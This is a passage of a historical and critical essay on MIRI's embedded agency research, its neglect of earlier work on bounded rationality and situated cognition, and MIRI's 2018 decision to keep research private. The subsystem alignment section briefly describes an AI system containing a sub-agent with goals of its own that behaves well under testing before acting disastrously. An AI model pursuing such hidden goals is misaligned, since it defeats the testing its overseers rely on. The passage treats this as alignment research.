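The sum covers every computable environment e that fits what AIXI has seen so far. The term length(e) is the length in bits of a program that produces e, and V(e, a) is the reward AIXI can expect in e if it takes action a now. Over its whole lifetime, AIXI's predictions can be only a limited amount worse than those of any given computer program, and the limit depends on that program's length.

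But no computer can run AIXI, so it is too big to appear in any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", because they seem to be made of different stuff from the world. They still admired AIXI. They felt they understood how Alexei works and wanted to understand Emmy equally well.

### The four problems

The first problem is decision theory, which is difficult even when the choice is as easy as taking $5 or $10. Suppose a program is designed to get as much money as possible and has access to its own source code. It searches for a proof of what each choice would bring, picks the better one if it finds a proof, and otherwise takes the $10.

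The program would take the $5 if it proved the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0." Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, implies that such a proof exists. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

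One remedy is to make the program try each option at random now and then, so that it learns what happens. But this can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the program applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read applicants' characters perfectly. She can't foresee a random theft, so the program may learn from its random trials that stealing is profitable, even though she wouldn't hire an applicant who steals as a matter of policy.

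An embedded agent also has to model a world that is too large for it to represent in full. Bayesian reasoners usually start with a list of possible worlds that includes the real one, and they can go badly wrong if it is missing. For example, someone might be certain that a coin has either a 40% or a 60% chance of landing heads, when it is actually fair. Chance runs of heads and tails will make her nearly certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and she will keep switching forever. An agent smaller than the world is always in something like this position. Its model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else.

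Robust delegation is the problem of trusting a successor more intelligent than you, such as a machine you have built or yourself in ten years. You have to tell it what you want, and an imperfect description can fail once something clever tries hard to satisfy it. This is Goodhart's law, and Demski and Garrabrant describe four forms of it. In one, the measure is only partly correlated with the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a slightly disappointing team. In another, someone mistakes a correlation for a cause, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In a third, an extreme choice falls outside the range where the correlation held, and in the fourth, another agent manipulates the measure.

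Subsystem alignment concerns conflicts inside a single agent. A system that searches widely for solutions to a problem may find one that itself pursues goals, and these may differ from the system's own. Evolution did something like this when it produced humans, who want many things besides offspring. Testing can't rule the danger out, because a short program can behave well for a very long time before it does something disastrous. As programs get longer, the longest possible delay grows faster than any computable function.

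Demski and Garrabrant regarded these as four views of one problem. They admitted that they were mostly reorganising the technical agenda Soares and Fallenstein had written in 2014.

### What the paper cites

The paper lists 63 references. They sort roughly like this:

| Kind of work | Items |
|---|---|
| Forum posts, blog posts and wiki articles | 25 |
| Reports on MIRI's own website | 6 |
| Other work on AI and decision theory, some of it by MIRI | 23 |
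| Philosophy | 4 |
| Economics and decision analysis | 3 |
| Mathematical logic | 2 |
| Psychology and other cognitive science | 0 |

Ten of the forum posts appeared on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote ten of the 63 items. The philosophical works are essays on Newcomb's problem by Nozick and by Gibbard and Harper, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*. Demski and Garrabrant use Nagel's title to describe a reasoner whose hypotheses all describe the world as if from outside, and they ask whether this is the right way to think. When they refer readers elsewhere for a general discussion, they nearly always cite another text by someone at MIRI.

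They did use the older tradition's terms. They want "boundedly rational" beliefs and a theory for "situated agents", and they note that some of MIRI's results apply only to "satisficers". They also mention the "classical symbol grounding problem", the question of how the symbols in a computer could come to mean anything. They name no source for any of these terms, though Herbert Simon introduced both bounded rationality and satisficing.

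This is certainly a citation gap. Whether it is also rediscovery depends on what the earlier writers had actually claimed.

### Six earlier answers

Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, complained in 1955 that the rational man of economic theory needed more knowledge and computing power than any organism has. A person selling a house can't work out the best price and date, so in Simon's model she sets a price she would accept and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. Like Demski and Garrabrant, he started from the idea that a reasoner much smaller than the world can't do what the ideal theory requires. But he mainly wanted to know how people and firms really choose. He did not ask what a limited reasoner ought to believe about an unproved theorem, or when it should trust a cleverer successor.

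For her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The machine could detect only a few events, such as someone pressing a button or opening a cover, and it often misidentified what its users were doing. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource and don't carry them out like a program. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water she relies on her skill.

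Demski and Garrabrant use almost the same example as Suchman. Before visiting a new city, they say, you plan your driving route but not your individual steps, and trust your future self with the rest. They then ask how a reasoner could justify this trust mathematically when Löb's theorem seems to forbid it, a question Suchman had no reason to ask.

The closest challenge to their framework came from Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT. In 1987 they described Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi tracked things by their current role, such as the bee it was chasing, without making plans or keeping a full model of the board. So a player can manage without Alexei's enormous model even in a video game, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as the easy case. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, said that the world is its own best model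 and built walking robots on similar lines.

If Agre, Chapman and Brooks are right, Emmy's small head matters less than it seems, because she can often look instead of remembering. But she can't look at things that don't exist, such as a successor she hasn't built yet or the result of an action she won't take. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made this point in 1994 and called such problems "representation-hungry". Nearly all of Demski and Garrabrant's problems are of this kind. Citing that argument would have helped them, because it explains why their work is still needed despite Pengi.

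Clark and David Chalmers questioned the boundary of the mind in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. Demski and Garrabrant also think an agent's boundary depends partly on where one draws it. They say that if two robots run the same code, one of them might consider that it controls both. Clark and Chalmers want to know what counts as someone's belief, whereas Demski and Garrabrant want to know how an agent can choose well if nobody can say exactly where it ends.

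The remaining two works are more like objections than predecessors. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human know-how does not consist of rules and facts that a programmer could write down. Later writers in this tradition think that abstract thought develops from bodily skill. The Philosopher's *Artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* summarises their view that even imagining a complicated geometric figure depends on an earlier bodily grasp of direction and gesture.

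Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They denied that a mind represents a ready-made world. Colours, for example, depend on the perceiver's visual system as well as on surfaces and light. They called this approach enactive because, in their view, a creature brings forth the world that matters to it by acting.

Someone who accepts Dreyfus or Varela will think MIRI was wrong to seek a formal theory of embedded agency, because no such theory exists. Demski and Garrabrant would have had to answer these writers' objections, not just cite them. They never tried, although philosophers had been debating the objections for decades.

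So the idea that real agents are small parts of the world was old, but none of these six works has a counterpart to MIRI's puzzles, such as the program whose proof about its own actions leads it to take $5. Most of the earlier writers wanted to explain or build creatures that cope with the world, while MIRI wanted a mathematical account of good reasoning for such creatures.

### The reasons on record

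Yudkowsky had known about Brooks's work for at least ten years and had rejected its approach. In *Selling Nonapples* (2008) he described Brooks's insect-like robots, which lift a leg higher when it hits an obstacle, without modelling the obstacle or planning a way round it. He thought engineers who followed this approach would know what to leave out (central planning, a world model) but not what to put in its place. He called such proposals "just protests" and compared them to a wagon-maker's decision to build wagons out of "nonwood".

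Yudkowsky preferred the work of Sebastian Thrun, whose team won a 2005 race for driverless cars across 212 km of desert. As far as Yudkowsky recalled, Thrun credited the win to combining uncertain information from many sensors in one probabilistic form. Thrun had also written the software for a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines, using a programming language built around probabilities. A commenter reported that a builder of champion football-playing robots liked Brooks's method, and that all the top teams were using it. Yudkowsky replied that he would treat his information as unstable until he had more evidence.

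His complaint was reasonable as advice to engineers, but it is an odd reason for MIRI to ignore the whole tradition, since Simon did say what to do instead of optimising. Much of *Embedded Agency* is also open to the same complaint, because it describes its agents as non-dualistic, non-Bayesian and lacking well-defined inputs and outputs. Demski and Garrabrant could fairly answer that they were describing a problem rather than proposing an architecture, but Dreyfus could have given the same answer.

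A second reason came up on the forum, when a reader asked whether embedded agency had any link with embodied cognition. The reply from MIRI's side was that bodies were not the point, since a program with no body still runs on hardware inside the world. Another member said that embodied cognition is concerned with how an agent is embodied, while embedded agency is concerned with the fact that it is embodied at all. The two programmes do differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes that programme as stressing the importance of an agent's physical body, and as rejecting or revising the idea that thinking is computation, an idea MIRI never doubted.

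The same reply named two closer relatives. One was the philosophers' project of "naturalising" concepts such as knowledge, which goes back to Quine. MIRI had even called its subject "naturalized agency" at first, and changed the name because computer scientists kept asking what it meant. The other was bounded optimality, a theory that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian worked out in the 1990s. They defined the best agent as the best program that a particular machine can run in a particular environment:

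best program = the p that maximises V(p, M, E), among all programs that fit on machine M

Demski and Garrabrant don't cite bounded optimality, although it is mathematical, it belongs to AI, and people on their own side saw it as closely related. This counts against the most natural defence of the citation gap, which is that they left out cognitive science only because it asked different questions. They could also have explained why bounded optimality didn't satisfy them. They object to another formal theory, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, because it relies on an imaginary designer who stands outside the universe and chooses which agent to put in, and the bounded optimality formula above has the same feature.

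Demski and Garrabrant wanted foundations for an embedded agent as strong as those Bayesian theory gives Alexei, and said that the answers "don't need to run". In a comment on *Embedded Agents*, the first of the forum posts, Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. He also quoted a colleague's story about a puzzle in which simple robots have to explore a maze. The colleague guessed solutions and looked for counterexamples, while Garrabrant started proving whatever he could about the robots. Garrabrant thought the story didn't quite capture his method but was the best description he had. When people asked him how to prepare for this research, he recommended introductory courses in every branch of mathematics and enough further study to understand fixed-point theorems.

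### Reasons one has to infer

Nobody at MIRI seems to have explained why they left out Simon or Suchman, so any explanation is inference. The most likely one is that MIRI's researchers started from Solomonoff induction, AIXI and mathematical logic, removed one unrealistic assumption at a time, and cited the people whose assumptions they were removing. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) similarly argued that the design of computers had strongly influenced models of thought across AI, and that biological intelligence was completely different.

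Vocabulary probably also mattered. Someone searching for "logical uncertainty" or "self-reference" won't find an anthropologist's study of a photocopier. But vocabulary can't explain why Demski and Garrabrant didn't cite Simon, because they were using his words. Lack of training may have played a part, as it did in the 2016 review. They may also have known Simon's work and thought such familiar terms didn't need a reference.

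The wish for theorems justifies their choice of reading only if alignment requires theorems. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (another name for MIRI's agenda), Rice and Manheim (2022) found that the agenda's supporters gave several different reasons for it. Some hoped to specify a safe agent from the ground up, or to predict what any agent would do, and a loose theory is little use for either purpose. Others only wanted to be less confused about agency. Rice and Manheim say that even an imprecise theory might be enough for that, in which case Suchman's example of the canoeist could have been as helpful as another proof. Demski and Garrabrant's conclusion that researchers are working with the wrong basic concepts sounds more like the second group.

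MIRI and academia neglected each other's work. Rice and Manheim wrote that none of the academic disciplines related to MIRI's agenda had embraced or fully evaluated it.

### Members who noticed

One critic shared MIRI's worries when starting a philosophy PhD, and attended its conferences and agreed with what was said. Later in a forum discussion, the critic was amazed that such careful people paid so little attention to fifty years of philosophy about agency. The critic now believed that we understand words like "intelligence" only through living things that eat, grow up and try not to die. Forum members replied that an AI acting in the physical world would also have reasons to protect itself, and asked whether chess programs and guided missiles weren't already worrying enough. One thought philosophers would have less to offer than neuroscientists. These replies reasonably answer the critic's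 view about life, but they don't explain why nobody had looked up the literature.

Chapman was a more awkward case because he had helped found the tradition and was writing for more or less the same readers. Long after Pengi, he started a website, Meaningness, where he argued that formal rationality works only with the help of other skills and that Bayesian reasoning is not a complete theory of knowledge. *Metarationality* (2017) describes excited scientists and engineers trying to work out what he meant, and a LessWrong member who felt that the Sequences already had plenty of interesting ideas and tools. Another member, who taught rationality, didn't plan to read Chapman, apparently because of the word "meta-rationality". So by then the community almost certainly knew about situated action, which some members liked and others found irritating or obscure.

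### The psychology that LessWrong adopted

Muehlhauser had told LessWrong's members in 2011 to look in cognitive science before philosophy, and they had been reading one part of it from the start. From the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran experiments in which people broke the rules of probability in predictable ways. In one, people gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union than to a break in relations alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, since both events together can't be more probable than one of them.

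*The Rationality Wars*, a LessWrong post, calls the idea that people are "massively flawed" something of a cornerstone of the community. The names Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong both come from this way of thinking. MIRI put *Heuristics and Biases*, a book of research papers, on its course list, and in a thread under *Book review*, community members discussed which chapters were most useful.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought Kahneman and Tversky had judged people by the wrong standard. He and Peter Todd wrote in 2000 that traditional models give decision-makers "supernatural powers of reason, limitless knowledge, and endless time". Real people have none of these, and according to Gigerenzer they do well with simple rules that suit their surroundings. A fielder can catch a high ball by adjusting her running to how the ball appears to move, without calculating where it will land. He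 also showed that people make far fewer mistakes about probability when the question uses frequencies, such as "how many out of 100". Gigerenzer (2018) complained that economists had treated departures from their theory as flaws in the mind rather than in the theory.

Gigerenzer's objection to the traditional models is very close to Demski and Garrabrant's objection to AIXI. All three argue that a standard only an unlimited reasoner could meet is little help to a limited one in deciding what to do. But LessWrong members mostly knew Gigerenzer as a defender of ordinary people's reasoning, and most of what they wrote about him concerned whether people are biased. They had access to his theory of bounded rationality but treated it as part of a different subject.

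The rationalists did not ignore Gigerenzer, though. Kaj Sotala wrote two sympathetic posts, one on whether several famous biases were biases at all and another on Gigerenzer's simple rules. *The Rationality Wars* sides with Kahneman and Tversky and calls Gigerenzer's larger claims "wildly overblown", but it also gives a case where the critics may be right. Experimenters asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent!". Those who agreed guessed that 63.5% of other students would agree too, and those who refused guessed 23.3%. This looks like a bias towards thinking that everyone is like oneself, but Bayes' rule gives estimates not far from the students' guesses. If you have no idea what share of people would agree, and your own answer is your only evidence, your estimate should be two-thirds if you agreed and one-third if you refused.

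In *Extreme rationality still not that great*, a former organiser of LessWrong events in Saint Petersburg re-examined the evidence for cognitive biases. In one meta-analysis, people weighed losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains, but in another the figure was only 1.31. The evidence for the conjunction fallacy held up better. Asking people about frequencies makes the fallacy less common but doesn't eliminate it.

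The organiser had more doubts about confirmation bias. In a well-known experiment, people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" will usually test 6, 8, 10 and rarely try a set that breaks that rule. Psychologists often took this as a wish to be proved right. But Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that such a test can still prove the guess wrong, and is often the better test when the true rule is narrow, as most useful rules are. The organiser also thought Yudkowsky trusted laboratory experiments too much, and recalled that he had answered critics of the conjunction research in a sharp and accusing tone.

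Psychologists themselves had not settled the matter. Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in 1996, saying he had misdescribed their work so badly that readers might be misled. The community therefore took a reasonable side in an open dispute. That side was also more convenient for people who hoped to teach better reasoning, since there is less to teach if people already reason well.

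### Predictive processing without the body

The community took its next theory from Clark himself. In *Book Review* (2017), Scott Alexander gave an enthusiastic account of Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*, a book about predictive processing. In this theory, each of the brain's many layers receives signals from the senses below and predictions from the layer above, and combines them by Bayes' theorem according to how precise each one is. If the two agree, the layer sends no error upwards. If a precise signal contradicts the prediction, the layer passes the error up and the higher layers revise their predictions. Most people don't notice the second "the" in "Paris in the the springtime", because the layers that predict good grammar correct the signal from the eyes.

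Alexander cheerfully admitted that he had not followed the literature, so he first saw the theory in its finished form. He liked Clark's interest in the body much less. He thought the theory was not a natural match for embodied cognition, and called that part of the book a hundred pages of "apologia". About a third of the book is on movement, and most of that didn't seem interesting to him, but he did explain its main idea, which is that the brain predicts very strongly that the arm has gone up, and the arm then moves, making the prediction true.

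This was important to Clark, who subtitled the book *Prediction, Action, and the Embodied Mind*. He distinguished a conservative reading of the theory, in which the brain builds a rich inner copy of the world, from a radical one, in which it predicts just enough to act. He too used the example of the fielder who catches a ball without calculating its path. Alexander was only one blogger, though a widely read one, and he may have been right that Clark overstated the link. But he kept the idea of the brain as a Bayesian reasoner, which LessWrong already liked, and skipped most of the material that Brooks and Varela would have recognised.

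### Newer work that joins the two

Some members tried to connect these subjects. Later posts that link to *Embedded Agents* include "Humans Are Embedded Agents Too" (2019) and "What Decision Theory is Implied By Predictive Processing?" (2020). Garrabrant later worked on Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework for describing the different ways to divide a world into an agent and its environment.

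The most promising bridge from the other side is active inference, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that extends predictive processing to action. An agent has a model p of how hidden states s of the world produce observations o, and a rough guess q about those states. It adjusts both its guess and its behaviour to reduce a quantity called free energy:

F = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)], where E is the average over the guess q

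F is never smaller than −ln p(o), which measures how surprising the observation is under the model. An agent that keeps F low therefore avoids surprises without calculating −ln p(o) exactly, which is usually far too hard. This gives a mathematical account of a limited reasoner that acts, which is roughly what MIRI was asking for and Suchman and Dreyfus did not offer.

Engineers and AI researchers have begun to use the theory. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) presents it as a formal version of both the predictive and the enactive views of living things. *Active Inference* (2026) considers it as a method for characterising agency in AI systems, and *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) draws on Friston's research and an earlier book by Varela and Humberto Maturana. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recommends enactivism as a basis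 for evaluating generative AI because it treats thinking as a continuing exchange between an agent and its surroundings. But not everyone remembers the older robotics. A blogger who asked *How come no one mentions Rodney Brooks in the LLM debates?* (2026) had never seen Brooks's architecture mentioned in the current arguments about language models.

Active inference doesn't solve Demski and Garrabrant's problems yet. An agent can make F as small as its model allows and still be badly wrong if the model leaves out the real world, like the person with two hypotheses about a fair coin. The theory also separates the agent from the world with a Markov blanket, a set of variables such as sensations and movements. Once you know these, learning the states inside gives you no more information about the states outside. The blanket is a precise boundary with inputs and outputs, which Emmy doesn't have.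 Friston holds that anything that lasts must have such a blanket. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that a blanket in a scientist's model need not correspond to any real boundary in nature.

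## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep its research private

In November 2018, soon after Demski and Garrabrant's posts on embedded agency, MIRI announced that it would share much less of its research with outsiders. Soares (2018) explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post that several colleagues helped write.

MIRI called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". The usual reason for release would be a specific expected safety benefit. Previously, researchers had needed a reason to keep a result private.

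### What MIRI hid and what it released

The policy mainly covered a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer makes many small adjustments to a network to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the resulting network in detail, so it is hard to tell how it works. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI that people could understand from the start. Its staff also tried to build parts of thinking in a form that people could follow, and ran experiments on some alignment problems. Soares said that they wrote a lot of their code in Haskell, but that he would not give technical details anytime soon.

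Meanwhile, MIRI continued its agent foundations research and published some of it. In a result written up in 2018, Sam Eisenstat considered a reasoner who assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while someone else chooses which theorems to prove to her. Under many ordinary Bayesian methods, the person choosing the proofs could push her probability for an unproved statement up and down forever. Eisenstat found starting probabilities that prevent this. MIRI described its public results for that year as interesting but not groundbreaking.

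By the time of MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), most of its other research was private too. MIRI's favourites among the public work were Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. The theory is for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false, such as someone who never considers that a coin might be fair. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

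MIRI withheld some research before it adopted the policy. According to one supporter, it took almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction. In an older exchange on LessWrong, a reader regretted that so much of the research was supposedly too dangerous to describe. Someone replied that not much was being held back, and that the reason was strategic, because a project to build safe AI could never gain a long-term lead if it shared every line of research before that research became dangerous. Soares did not use this argument in 2018.

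### Deconfusion

Soares thought the policy would make little sense to anyone who didn't know what MIRI's research was for. He called the purpose of the research "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly "accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's first example was infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused, but that by the age of twenty he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since then. If you put eight new items at the front of an endless list, you can still number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the new list is the same size as the old one, and "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Soares could learn this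 without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because someone who has resolved a confusion can pass the benefit on.

He thought the same had happened with AI risk. In 1998, serious people said that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. By 2018, a fourteen-year-old could get past such mistakes by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bourgon (2024), MIRI's chief executive, recalled in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI's founders had started from the same mistaken belief as those people in 1998.

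Soares valued logical induction for the same reason. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could. He cared less about the particular algorithm or theorems. His view is a partial answer to the reviewers who had asked in 2016 what such work was good for. It also makes progress hard to check, since people can feel less confused when they aren't. Soares admitted that the evidence had to come mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. The natural test, on his own account, is whether strangers who read the work think more clearly afterwards, which nobody can check while a result is private.

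He also gave deconfusion as a reason for his discomfort with academic publishing. He knew of no venue in AI where an author could say "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". Y usually sounds obvious once stated, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. He apologised that his papers for academic venues explained poorly what had confused him. This is the argument from awkward fit again. It is plausible for computer science conferences but weaker for philosophy, where journals regularly publish papers written to clear up a confusion.

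### The reasons for secrecy

Many of MIRI's staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing, and they wanted to understand alignment before anyone built a machine as capable as a person. This urgency was a reason to keep the work private rather than post it immediately only because Soares also thought that explaining it took a lot of time.

He believed MIRI would get the important insights sooner if its researchers did not have to write for outsiders or defend their intuitions to them. He worked this way himself. While working on the new programme, he had solved the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda about how a system can trust its successors. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI still called it forthcoming the next year, and did not list it among the highlights of 2020.

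Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. Machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction or functional decision theory, and people who read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it had done the work. He said that withholding results would have felt like a much greater loss if other researchers in the field had been equally worried about the same confusions.

Soares worried that an insight meant for safety might help other people build more powerful AI. One of his examples, interval arithmetic, replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes computers more trustworthy but no faster, and he thought MIRI should share its discoveries widely if they were like this. His other example, probability theory, can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the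 methods that can. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

Soares added that this danger would matter less if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone. Deep learning's later success makes the danger look smaller in hindsight, at least for the work outsiders can read.

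A researcher on a small team that worked with Soares gave a numerical version of this argument. Suppose that sharing a project's ideas has a 15% chance of greatly speeding up AI development, whether or not the project succeeds. If that would do as much harm as the project's success would do good, a team with a 10% chance of success should not share. But the researcher added that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance. As the project went on, the researcher wanted it to become less private, because the team could get feedback on its ideas only by sharing them.

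Soares's last reason was psychological. Researchers tended to "flinch away" from having ideas they knew might be dangerous. At MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming for longer. Under the new policy, they could talk to each other first and decide later whether an idea was safe to publish. Soares said this had been worthwhile even when the fears turned out to be silly.

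These reports came from people who knew what the retreats were meant to achieve, so they are weak evidence that the retreats worked. They also support only private discussion, while MIRI's policy restricted publication too. Most research groups talk privately and then publish what they find. A commenter suggested that MIRI do the same after Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. The commenter wrote that nobody wanted MIRI to broadcast its discussions, but that it could put even rough notes online once it understood a subject well enough to be confident that they were safe.

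### Faraday's notebooks

Soares's main historical example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many electric and magnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could express only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put it into a few equations. Most scientists could safely have skipped the notes and waited for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could do the same with MIRI's "rambling".

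The story supports him on one point, since Faraday did not need to persuade everyone of a half-formed theory before somebody improved it. But Faraday published his experiments, starting in 1831, in a long series of papers for the Royal Society, which he later collected in three volumes. Maxwell was a baby when the series began and never worked in Faraday's laboratory. He read the published papers as a young man and started to turn them into mathematics in the 1850s. Even his version had twenty equations at first, and others, especially Oliver Heaviside, later reduced them to the four that students learn.

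So Faraday's ideas reached their final form because strangers could read them. Under a policy like MIRI's, he would have had to pick out someone like Maxwell in advance. MIRI could still share results with selected groups, and Soares invited interested researchers to get in touch. But as the LessWrong commenter who asked for rough notes pointed out, the people most likely to improve an idea may not have entered the field yet.

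Soares's other example, Archimedes, does not support his case either. Archimedes anticipated parts of calculus by almost two thousand years. He explained how he found his results in a letter, but European mathematicians did not have it when they developed calculus. A scholar recovered the letter only in 1906.

### Costs that MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

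- MIRI would attract fewer researchers and have fewer chances to try out working with them.
- Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that could have speeded up their own work.
- Visitors and outside scholars would give MIRI less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and have social costs.

MIRI hoped to make up for some of the lost recruits, and Soares was not very worried about slowing down other people. He expected nothing to offset the other drawbacks.

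Soares also used them to explain why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. Before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought many AI researchers together to discuss safety, few people besides MIRI were drawing attention to the problem, and MIRI needed to publish to be heard. By 2018 he thought that most people worried about advanced AI were already busy with outreach, and that MIRI was better at research. Donations had already allowed MIRI to ignore journals, and having just had its best year for them, it could also do without readers, at least for a time.

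### How outsiders reacted

Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, thought the decision made sense for an organisation that cared only about making progress. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone had taught him to follow his own questions. But Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for building a field. David Manheim had seen the same flinching in his work on biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case they give someone ideas.

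A doctoral student planning a dissertation on how to limit what AI systems do worried about spending years on something MIRI had already found. Another commenter, John Maxwell, offered the kind of outside criticism MIRI stood to lose. He noticed that the announcement used "optimization" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and changing the world to suit one's preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that conflating them was causing MIRI unnecessary confusion. He may have been wrong, but MIRI was trying to remove this kind of mistake, and he could point it out only because the announcement was public.

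Donors had a harder problem, because they could not judge research they could not see. One of them, who compared AI safety organisations in a long review every December, had given to MIRI for years but stopped in 2018, mainly because of the policy. The donor accepted that some research might have to be secret, and that refusing to fund it would tempt people to reveal dangerous ideas for money. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. The donor suggested that a few large funders might read the private work and vouch for it, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

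A supporter replied that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was public. Most academics and companies took no interest, and the few outsiders who did, including Christiano and Dai, mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. This is partly true, but another member cited an exception, Open Philanthropy's grant after the favourable review of the logical induction paper. That could not have happened if MIRI had kept the paper private.

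The effects on funding and hiring were mixed. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported that the fundraiser had fallen well short of its $1 million target and raised less than the previous year's. MIRI named the policy and the low price of cryptocurrency as possible causes, but could not say how much each had mattered. Open Philanthropy made its much larger grant soon afterwards. Hiring held up quite well. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight of the roughly ten researchers it had planned to add in two years, and it expected a ninth.

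Secrecy sometimes extended to colleagues. A former researcher recalled that MIRI told staff not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to go to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Some LessWrong members thought this absurd, while others considered it normal for an organisation that really had secrets. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes an attractive alternative, a central institute, closed to outsiders, where the best researchers can share dangerous ideas openly and safely. It concludes that MIRI had not lived up to its potential to be that institute.

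### How the private research turned out

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new programme but disappointment with its concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. They had been moving too slowly for the time they thought remained. Some staff left, and a few stayed to try to salvage what they could.

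Soares deserves credit for saying this plainly, since he could have kept it quiet more easily than most research directors. But he did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and nobody outside MIRI could help him find out. A failed project can still warn others away from a dead end, but MIRI described only this one's aims and outcome, not the technical work, so anyone who now looks for an alternative to gradient descent may repeat it.

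Ambitious research usually fails, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. MIRI might have failed more slowly if it had stopped to write papers. But the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz pointed to a drawback of secret projects that is missing from Soares's list. When people inside such a project disagree about its direction, they can't easily call in outside experts. At MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had helped originate the ideas and also had to decide when to give up on them.

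### How much of the separation was due to secrecy

Most of MIRI's distance from academia predated the policy. Yudkowsky had written the Sequences and argued with Muehlhauser about philosophy years earlier, and the missing references that reviewers noticed in 2016 were in papers that MIRI had released. Keeping its own results private also did not prevent MIRI from reading other people's research, yet the embedded agency posts, which were public, did not mention Simon or Suchman.

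MIRI's contact with journals also continued after it made its research private. *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus* a year after the announcement. In 2020 the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a paper by Kosoy and Appel, apparently a successor to the draft Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read in 2016. Both papers grew out of work MIRI had begun when it was more open.

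Because of the policy, it is impossible to say whether the 2017 programme reinvented anything. Its researchers thought about their code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic and computer science with a large literature. They may have known that literature very well, since MIRI had hired Kmett. But referees couldn't check this, and specialists couldn't tell the researchers whether someone had already tried their approach.

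### MIRI's return to the public

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans, supported both of its research programmes on a smaller scale and spent more time debating others in the field. Its leaders began to publish their opinions at length, which were bleak. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he could see no way out "through hard work alone".

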